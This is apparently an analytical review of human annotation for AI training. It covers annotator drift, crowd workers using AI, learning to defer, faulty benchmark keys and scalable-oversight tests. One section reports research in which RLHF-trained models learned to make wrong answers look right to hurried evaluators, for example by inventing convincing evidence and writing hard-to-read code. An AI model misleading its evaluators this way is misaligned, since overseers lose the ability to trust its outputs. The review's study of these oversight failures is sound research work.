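CIFAR-10H is a collection of human labels for 10,000 small photographs. Each of 2,571 crowd workers sorted 200 pictures into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, with ten attention checks mixed in. Their average accuracy was 94.9%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined the answers in their original order and found 18 annotators whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first 100 pictures and the second 100. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks. Other annotators stayed accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures don't explain the drops.

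One annotator got nine of the ten checks right, but her accuracy fell to about 15% around pictures 100 to 120 before it recovered. With ten checks among 210 items, a check comes about once every 21 items, so a short lapse can fall almost entirely between two checks.

Only eighteen annotators (0.7%) had drops this large, and with so many annotators, a few of the smaller ones probably happened by chance. But sorting photographs is quick and easy, so the figure is a poor guide to how people tire when comparing long answers.

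For a more demanding task, Mou and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms at workshops. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly clear, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. At those rates, 1,000 healthy women would get about 173 false alarms in the early morning and 283 in the late morning.

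Specificity alone can't show that the radiologists got worse at reading images. We also need the share of cancers they detected. If that share rose in the late morning, they may have shifted their standard and become more willing to call an image suspicious.

Mou and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Vosshenrich and colleagues, which compared 117,402 draft reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions their supervisors approved. The drafts became less similar to the final versions over the workday. Similarity partly recovered around midday, but the recovery was smaller toward the end of the week. The midday recovery points to fatigue, since people don't usually regain lost knowledge that quickly. However, the measure is indirect, because a supervisor may rewrite a report whose diagnosis was right.

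### When agreement falls over weeks

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. All three were native speakers. After a training round, they worked through seven batches in about ten weeks. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

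The best predictor of agreement on a tweet was how close together in time the three students had labeled it:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Tweet length and the students' speed made almost no difference to agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement stayed high. Agreement fell most sharply, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches, after their speed had leveled off.

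Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time are similarly alert and interpret borderline cases in the same way. But nobody assigned the timing at random. The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines at the university, and the students spread that work over many more days, so a long gap between labels may be a sign that students were busy and distracted rather than a cause of disagreement. Three people who label the same tweet within a minute are also probably working side by side. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still talk, so some of the 0.98 agreement may come from discussion.

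The study also looked for signs that annotators were labeling without paying attention. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the students. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it appears, because even a perfectly attentive annotator would produce runs averaging 1.6 if the tweets arrived in random order with the final dataset's shares of 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral.

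Most disagreements were between negative and neutral. If each student's boundary between those labels had shifted independently, agreement would have fallen even if everyone had stayed equally attentive. Repeating some items without telling the students would have helped distinguish shifting boundaries from declining attention, because a shifting boundary changes a student's answers mostly in one direction.

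Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend setting a fixed time window for each batch and monitoring run lengths, both of which take little effort. But a fixed window can increase agreement between annotators without improving their accuracy, since people who work together can also make the same mistakes.

### Learning on the job

Annotators can also improve. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people identified social influence in AI-generated dialogues written to show how someone might manipulate an adolescent. Ten were experts in psychology or communication, and 15 were teachers, parents or adolescents. For each dialogue, they chose from a list of 20 techniques, such as flattery, and described the manipulator's intentions, the target's reactions and the possible consequences.

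Each person labeled 30 dialogues in the first week and about 175 more over the next two weeks. They then labeled the original 30 again from scratch. The experts changed more:

| | Experts, first → second round | Non-experts, first → second round |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences listed per dialogue | 2.28 → 3.27 | 2.45 → 2.51 |
| Intentions listed per dialogue | 1.49 → 1.91 | 1.69 → 1.62 |
| Agreement within the group on techniques | 0.383 → 0.405 | 0.290 → 0.286 |

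Agreement across all 25 people rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which wasn't statistically significant. Yet the average time per dialogue fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes, and average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. Certainty rose in every group, including those whose agreement didn't improve, so developers shouldn't treat a more confident annotator as a more accurate one.

The annotators assigned 1,821 technique labels in the first round and 1,816 in the second, but on average they kept only 65% of the labels for each technique. Some changes look like refinement. The vague category "liking" lost a quarter of its labels, while the more specific "labeling" gained 46%.

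Markiewicz and colleagues then tested whether early or late labels were more useful to AI models. They gave one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, a few labeled dialogues as examples in its prompt, and trained another, Llama 3.1 8B, on the labels. The score is the number of techniques that both the model and the majority of annotators named, divided by the number that either named:

| Model | Early labels | Late labels |
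|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 3 examples | 0.4523 | 0.4534 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 10 examples | 0.4874 | 0.4962 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 30 examples | 0.5214 | 0.5363 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.2684 | 0.2753 |

Late labels did better every time, though the differences are small. With no examples or training, the models scored 0.3833 and 0.1235.

The test doesn't establish that the late labels were more accurate. Its correct answers were the same annotators' labels from the middle of the study. The early labels came before a session, held after the first round, in which the researchers answered questions and cleared up technical misunderstandings. The test labels and the late labels came after it, so the late labels could match the test better just because they follow the same later interpretation of the task. When the researchers counted a technique as present if as few as two of five annotators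 named it, the difference between early and late labels was no longer meaningful.

The experts' longer lists are better evidence of learning, because the second-round descriptions were also generally more detailed and covered a wider range of effects. A panel of outside specialists could have settled whether the additions were correct.

### Shifting standards and missing opinions

An annotator's answers can change without drift. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* who had rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. She probably had no opinion of the reply and gave a number because the task required one.

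One study examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical response twice with scores at least 15 points apart. It attributed 25 to the lack of any real opinion and 14 to judgments made up on the spot, depending on what caught the annotator's attention. In four cases the annotator seemed to have misunderstood the task, and in one she had a real but unsettled view. To show drift, developers therefore have to look at the direction of the changes. If 20 of 100 repeated ratings change, with ten going up and ten going down, the changes are noise. If 18 of the 20 go up, the annotator has probably become more generous.

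Ghafouri and colleagues also studied 100 people's ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When two requests asked for the same thing in different words, an annotator's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

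A routine decision about whom to exclude can therefore change what a model learns about harm, though the new verdicts may be no better than the old ones. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent even if she gives it little thought, which may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Removing people at random would probably also flip some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtering improves reward models. They also point out that repeats won't reveal an annotator who consistently misreads the criteria, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers also meant emotional support.

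*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) was designed to detect drift in its annotators' judgments. Two of the researchers judged whether 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers were annoying. In each batch, 40 early items were disguised and repeated later, and the two annotators gave the same label as before 76% and 84% of the time. The first annotator found 11.5% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a set labeled later, which fits her impression that the task was making her more sensitive. The second annotator's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The later set contained different examples, so drift may not explain all of either change.

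The annotators saw older and newer papers in random order, so any drift affected both groups about equally and the comparison between them remained valid. The same precaution would help in RLHF. If annotators rate the old model in January and the new one in June, a change in their standards looks like a change in the model. Developers can avoid this by mixing outputs from both models in the same session.

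Zamaraeva and colleagues also kept some older papers in the second batch because how often a category appears can affect how readily people apply it. As a model improves, bad responses become rarer, and annotators may start to mark down responses they would once have accepted.

### When annotators ask an AI

OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wanted, and then rate and critique several replies, as Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) for the news site 404 Media. Cox's follow-up, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (September 2026), describes contractors fired for having an AI do this kind of work. One contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of their work.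 Mercor, which hires some of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

The accounts come from a few anonymous contractors and some internal documents, so they don't show how common the practice is. It is also hard to detect. The documents forbid reviewers from using AI-detection software because it is unreliable, so reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. The first two signs appear only in written critiques, and a contractor who asks a chatbot which reply is better and then selects that reply leaves no text to inspect.

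AI-written labels can be more accurate than the annotator's own and still hide a knowledge gap. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about drug doses and gets 90 right. An annotator working alone judges 75 of the answers correctly. If she instead asks a copy of the chatbot, and it approves all 100 answers, her labels are right 90% of the time, which equals the deference baseline. But she has approved all ten wrong doses, so her labels can't help correct them.

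An annotator who consults a chatbot would also get better quality scores, because she would probably do better on items with known answers, label repeated items consistently, and agree with colleagues who asked the same chatbot. Five such colleagues in effect give one opinion, so a majority vote among them adds nothing. When she worked alone, she was often wrong when she disagreed with the model, but the developers could see the disagreement. Without it, they have no reason to give her a reference book or find someone better qualified. Relying on the chatbot may also erode her skill over time.

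Developers who openly use an AI judge can take its limits into account. The harm here comes from labels that developers mistake for independent human judgments.

Cox also spoke to a contractor for several AI companies who said they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Hidden repeats would reveal the random choices, which match only half the time, but could miss the deliberate ones, because someone who always picks the worst response is consistent. Comparisons with an obvious answer would catch both.

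### Deciding when to rely on a drifting expert

If an expert's accuracy changes during the day, a system can send her cases only when she is likely to do better than the model. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. Earlier methods usually treated the expert's accuracy as constant over time. Mou and colleagues introduced a version that follows its changes. The ideal rule is to pass case *x* to the expert at time *t* if

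$$a_t(x) \ge \max_y \, p_y(x)$$

where *aₜ(x)* is the probability that the expert gets the case right at that time and *p<sub>y</sub>(x)* is the probability that *y* is the correct answer. The right-hand side is therefore the chance that the model's best guess is correct. If that chance is 85% for an X-ray, the system should send it to a radiologist who is right 90% of the time on such images in the morning, and keep it once her accuracy falls to 78%.

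Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so the system learns to estimate them. It has one output for each possible answer and one for deferring to the expert. Training strengthens the output for the correct answer, and it also strengthens the deferral output whenever the expert was right. Mou and colleagues prove that, with a flexible enough model, the best solution to this training problem follows the ideal rule.

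A recurrent neural network tracks changes over time by carrying information from one case to the next. With each new case, it also receives a record of whether the expert's last checked answer was right. The system gets this result only for cases it sent to her, so in between it keeps the last known one.

The main tests used simulated experts. In the photograph task, the simulated expert's chance of being right followed the accuracy curve of one of three CIFAR-10H annotators, whom the researchers chose because their accuracy changed so clearly. The table shows the accuracy of the model and expert together:

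| Pattern in the expert's accuracy | Method that ignores time | Drift-aware, without feedback | Drift-aware, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapses late in the session | 90.4% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Lapses briefly, then recovers | 91.5% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| Declines late, partly recovers | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Most of the gain came from learning in advance when the expert tends to do badly. Using the expert's recent correctness added at most 0.36 points. It added more when the expert departed from the learned pattern, up to 0.58 points for the first annotator when the researchers introduced an unexpected drop in performance.

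On chest X-rays, the drift-aware system scored an image with a given abnormality higher than one without it 83.6% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the method that ignores time. Mou and colleagues based the simulated radiologist's changes in skill on the study of trainees' reports, but exaggerated them because realistic changes were too small to affect the decisions. In a third task, detecting hate speech, the gains were 0.9 to 1.4 points with invented patterns of fatigue and practice.

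The researchers also replayed the three CIFAR-10H annotators' real answers, which checks the assumption that accuracy depends only on time and not on the picture. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance with only 200 answers per person. The accuracy curves used in training came from these same answers, so the replay doesn't show that the system could predict a new session or a new annotator.

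Two practical problems remain. If the system stops sending cases to a tired expert, it gets no evidence of whether she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check. Someone must also find out afterwards whether the expert was right, which is feasible when a later test can check a diagnosis but much harder when the expert's opinion is the best evidence available.

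Tracking drift helps only if the expert is sometimes more reliable than the model and sometimes less. If the model is always more reliable, the rule never defers to the expert, who then no longer checks anything.

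## What labeling studies show when the model outperforms its annotators

An annotator can correct a model only on questions where she is right and the model is wrong. To count these questions, researchers need reliable answers from another source, which most labeling projects don't have. These projects usually report how often annotators agree with one another instead.

### What agreement rates measure

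*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project, had annotators compare summaries of the same text. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to nearly any written request. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai, Jones and colleagues, crowd workers chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies at each turn. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) had professionals compare finished work from their own occupation without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it.

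| Who labeled | Compared with | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators of summaries, 2020 | Researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT annotators who passed a screening test, 2022 | Each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT annotators hired without the test, 2022 | Each other | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's crowd workers, 2022 | Researchers | 63% |
| GDPval's professionals, 2025 | Each other | 71% |

Two people who picked at random would agree half the time. If two annotators are each right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, then

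$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement rate of 72.6% is equally consistent with annotators who are each right 84% of the time and annotators who are each right 16% of the time. The first is far more plausible on most requests, but the second may be true where a false belief is common.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their labels reflected the tastes of a few people. They trained reward models on labels from four fifths of the annotators and used them to predict the choices of the rest. The models were 69.6% accurate on those choices, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on. The models therefore generalized to other annotators, but they would also reproduce a mistake that most annotators make.

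In the 2020 project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, though voting doesn't correct mistakes that the annotators share.

Bai and colleagues describe a mistake that their annotators shared. They told crowd workers to reward only honest answers but didn't expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies containing broken links, which one click would have exposed. Their reward model also made a bad mistake when comparing two replies that Anthropic's researchers had written by hand to a question about how US presidential elections work. One reply admitted to not knowing, and the other confidently said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of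 them. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The reward model strongly preferred the confident reply. It had learned only from model-written text, so a human-written pair designed to mislead it may have been unusually hard.

The researchers also found that the reward model predicted people's choices less well when both replies were good. They offer three explanations, which their data can't separate: good replies may be harder to tell apart, the reward model had fewer of them to learn from, and two good replies differ less in quality. The first would matter most here, because it would mean that annotators' judgments get less reliable as the model improves.

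GDPval's professionals spent an average of over an hour on each comparison and agreed with each other about as often as InstructGPT's contractors had. The professionals' tasks were much harder, so they may well have judged better, but agreement rates can't show whether they did.

### Training against evaluators who cannot check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used tasks with known answers, which let them check whether people's verdicts were right.

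In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so an evaluator reading at an ordinary speed could finish about a fifth of one. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a given problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge the program and could run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

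The researchers trained both models with RLHF. For the passages, they tried one reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and another that learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

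People then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which:

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

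Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The last row shows the false-positive rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increase.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's outputs than on the original model's, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the increase. They didn't try less hard on the trained model's outputs, since they used the full three minutes on the passages for both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

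The trained models had become better at making wrong answers look right. In answers about the passages, the model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The trained model's programs had fewer separate, readable parts, so evaluators relied more on tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the dataset's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

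As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on whether the output was correct. The models then produced correct outputs more often, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

### What the critique changed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), inspected the code and found that during training the model received a heavily shortened version of each passage, under 500 tokens long. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage, only the question, the two possible answers and the argument.

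The researchers then retrained with the general reward, giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. This required a newer model that could handle longer text, and they also prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had gone from about 52% to about 50% in the original setup. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the newer model or the new prompt also made a difference.

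The critique also has gaps, since Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs. In a reply on the same page, the original researchers write that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that many companies also shorten texts in training.

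The critique doesn't change the finding that people approved more wrong outputs after the model was trained, but it undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, which *The Policy Cliff* and others cite the experiment to support. In the passage task, the judge couldn't see the evidence, and the policy usually couldn't either. A policy that can't see the evidence can raise its score only by being more persuasive. A model that knows more than its annotators can also raise its score by being right, at least when they recognize the right answer, and the experiment doesn't show whether training would favor persuasiveness or correctness in such a model.

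The result still suggests how little a hurried evaluator adds. With the general reward, people's verdicts were right 59% of the time before training and 52% after. Accepting every answer would have been right about 52% of the time before training and 50% after, so people's advantage over that baseline shrank from about seven percentage points to about two.

### Experts, non-experts and models on the same questions

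Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 multiple-choice questions so that a web search wouldn't give away the answers. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after excluding questions where they later recognized a flaw. Highly skilled people from other fields spent over half an hour per question with full web access and got 34%.

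Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the non-experts knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 12% of the answers. So a clever annotator with a search engine and plenty of time is a poor judge of answers to such questions.

The hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the benchmark came out. By September 2026 the top score on the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, was 95.45%, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. The experts' 65% isn't directly comparable, because it covers the full set and the subset contains only questions that the experts got right. It is safe to say that models now answer questions whose answers most educated people couldn't check.

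Even a specialist's labels become hard to use when the model is this accurate. Suppose a specialist who is right on 74% of a set of questions checks a model that is right on 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. On 100 questions, a developer who treated the specialist's answers as the truth would fix about four of the model's five errors but introduce about 25 new ones. When exactly one of the two is right, it is the model 87% of the time.

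OpenAI's HealthBench, from May 2025, scores replies to 5,000 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote, such as mentioning a particular warning sign. Physicians also wrote replies of their own. One group worked without AI, a second could start from replies by OpenAI's models of August and September 2024, and a third could start from replies by its April 2025 models. The physicians without AI scored below the models. On average, those who started from the 2024 replies improved on them, but those who started from the April 2025 replies did not.

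The result is weak evidence about who gives better care, because writing chatbot replies isn't a physician's normal work and long replies have more room to meet the criteria. An AI judge also did the scoring. The second and third groups matter more for oversight than the first, because editing a model's answer is close to what an annotator does when she corrects one. Within about eight months, the average correction had stopped helping. The criteria still came from physicians, who could say what a good reply should contain even after they could no longer write a better one. This fits the idea that judging work is easier than producing it.

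### Specialists as graders of frontier models

Several recent projects rely on that advantage by having specialists grade outputs against written criteria. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two domain experts judged sources using editorial standards that other people had written. Their agreement was 0.83 on the type of source and 0.69 on a second standard, for which the researchers' minimum was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Written standards evidently help people apply a rule in the same way, whether or not the rule is up to date.

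Researchers use specialists to validate AI judges. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three experts and an AI judge rated the same 108 responses on 12 cancer cases, and gave the same rating 80.1% of the time on average. The researchers chose the cases deliberately rather than at random. A judge that marks every criterion as met can also have high raw agreement with the experts if they mark most criteria as met.

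The order of steps can also inflate such figures. The three annotators in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) first graded business cases themselves, then reviewed the AI judge's scores and called 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. Approving an existing score is easier than arriving at it independently, and the paper warns against reading the result as exact agreement.

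*A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) uses AI judges to check clinicians' grading. A clinician writes the criteria for a medical task, weighted from 1 to 5, and a second clinician reviews them. The first clinician then marks whether each model's response meets each criterion, and three frontier models grade the same responses. If at least two of the three disagree with the clinician, she reviews the item again, and her second verdict is final.

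Sending an item back to a clinician when her label differs from the models' majority view should catch slips, such as an overlooked sentence, with little extra work. But this can only move her labels toward the majority view. An item on which she and the models make the same mistake never comes back, and a clinician who has learned that the models are usually right may give in on the rare item where she was right. The graders are also the models under test. Sending back a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed would give the clinicians a chance to find shared mistakes.

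### When the experts' answer key is wrong

The studies so far take the answer key as correct. On the hardest benchmarks, that assumption has failed repeatedly.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many fields. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions that had no images and found that 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points, directly conflicted with published research (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*). According to an update to the same post, the benchmark's own team checked and got 18%. On a subset of health questions, the team's rate of expert disagreement was 18% or 25%, depending on how it counted. The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers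 are wrong* that reviewers of the original questions had spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to verify the answer fully.

Haste is only part of the explanation. The organizers accepted questions that leading models got wrong, and this filter also lets through questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. If models can solve 80% of the sound questions, 190 sound ones remain after filtering. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones get through too, because a model that gives the true answer appears to fail. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. If models can solve 95% of the sound questions, it rises to about half. As models improve, errors in the key account for a larger share of their apparent failures. The clinical comparison uses a similar filter, keeping a task only if three frontier models score below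 0.60 on average.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation. Several leading models attempted each question eight times, to show where they consistently contradicted the key, and in-house experts made the final decision. For questions that looked repairable, two teams of experts proposed corrections independently. The outcome was:

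| Result of the review | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as written | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 46% |
| Unresolved | 689 | 28% |

The repaired questions included some that were ambiguous or left out a condition needed to solve them, as well as some with wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Part of this gain may come from the method, because reviewers who see that several models' answers differ from the answer key will look harder at that question than at one where the models' answers match an incorrect key.

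FrontierMath had more careful checks. Mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, which can take a researcher hours or days to solve. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be safe. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), followed in June and addressed errors in 42% of problems. So the specialists' estimate of their error rate had been several times too low, and models helped to reveal it.

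### Tests that reject correct code

Automatic tests can contain the same kind of mistake. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. Each problem has hidden tests, and the model's solution must pass all of them. In 2024, OpenAI had three experienced engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what happened when it looked again. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

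- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description never asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, while the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

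About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. The audit covered only problems that o3 struggled with, so it doesn't show whether tests for the remaining problems accept faulty code.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that had memorized the original fix would pass such tests, while a good engineer who had never seen it would fail. If these tests were used as a training reward, they would favor recall of old fixes over sound engineering. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and turned to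 privately written tasks with specialist graders, as in GDPval.

### From crowd workers to specialists

Anthropic's early data came largely from people on a general crowd-work platform, and at one stage about 20 of them produced roughly 80% of it. Bai and colleagues chose whom to keep mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, because this was easier to judge than the accuracy of their labels. Today, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. Much of the human effort goes into writing prompts and into difficult tasks at the limit of what models can do. A contract for about $500,000 is considered small, and developers have to book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead.

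Specialists' time limits how much they can label. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons of helpfulness for its 2022 models. At GDPval's pace of an hour each, the same number would take 65 people a year of full-time work. Developers therefore reserve specialists for small, valuable sets of questions and train AI judges to imitate them. GDPval's automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the professionals agreed with one another.

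For questions of fact, hiring specialists mostly postpones the problem. A chemist can correct answers that a crowd worker would have to take on trust, and her labels are worth paying for as long as the model makes mistakes that chemists recognize. How long that lasts varies by field. In HealthBench's editing task, the physicians' advantage over the model disappeared between two generations of models. The advantage may last longer where specialists have information that the model lacks, as when a physician has examined the patient.

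Specialists can also still help after a model outperforms them. They can decide what a good answer should contain, as HealthBench's physicians did, and rule on disputes between a model and an answer key. In the audits of 2026, they mostly ruled on disputes, and a specialist who couldn't have found an error unaided could often confirm it once a model had flagged it. But specialist review left 689 questions in Humanity's Last Exam unresolved. Some needed expertise that the reviewers didn't have, and on others the experts disagreed, so a developer who wanted to train on these questions would first have to find someone who knows more than both the writers and the reviewers.

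## Giving evaluators search, critiques and debates

When nobody available knows more than the model, developers can give evaluators tools such as a search engine, a critique of the answer, or a debate between two AI systems. To test whether a tool works, researchers need questions that the evaluators can't answer but somebody else can.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Cotra proposed a design for such tests called sandwiching. The model knows more about a subject than the non-experts in the test but less than the experts. The non-experts use the model to work out their answers without help from the experts, who supply the answer key. A method that brings the non-experts close to the experts' level might still work later, when the model knows more than any human expert.

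In an early test in 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. Some questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about long stories, and people had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. On both, people with the model did better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues credited the strategies that participants described, such as cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

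Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found a different pattern. On MMLU, people who gave the right final answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who gave a wrong one. People who sent no messages did best. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. If cross-examination were producing the right answers, we would expect longer conversations to lead to them more often.

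The researchers suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose a person knows 40 of 100 answers, and the model gets 65% right both on those questions and on the rest. If she answers the 40 herself and copies the model on the other 60, she gets 40 + 39 = 79 right. If a later model gets 90 right, including all 40 that she knows, the same strategy gives 90, which is what the model scores alone.

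The correlation doesn't prove that people worked this way, since hard questions probably also lead to longer conversations. And the strategy can't explain the gain on QuALITY, where nobody knew the story beforehand and the length of the conversation made no difference. People lacked time on that task, and a model that can find the relevant passage saves time.

### When research made people surer of wrong answers

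Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know. Each question had two possible answers.

An extended version of the paper (2025) describes the smaller experiment in detail. Each of 192 people answered four questions, and GPT-3.5, asked directly, answered three of them correctly. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after chatting with the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its answers.

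Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the planned tests didn't confirm the difference. When the researchers looked only at questions that the model had got wrong, the people who had read both arguments did significantly better.

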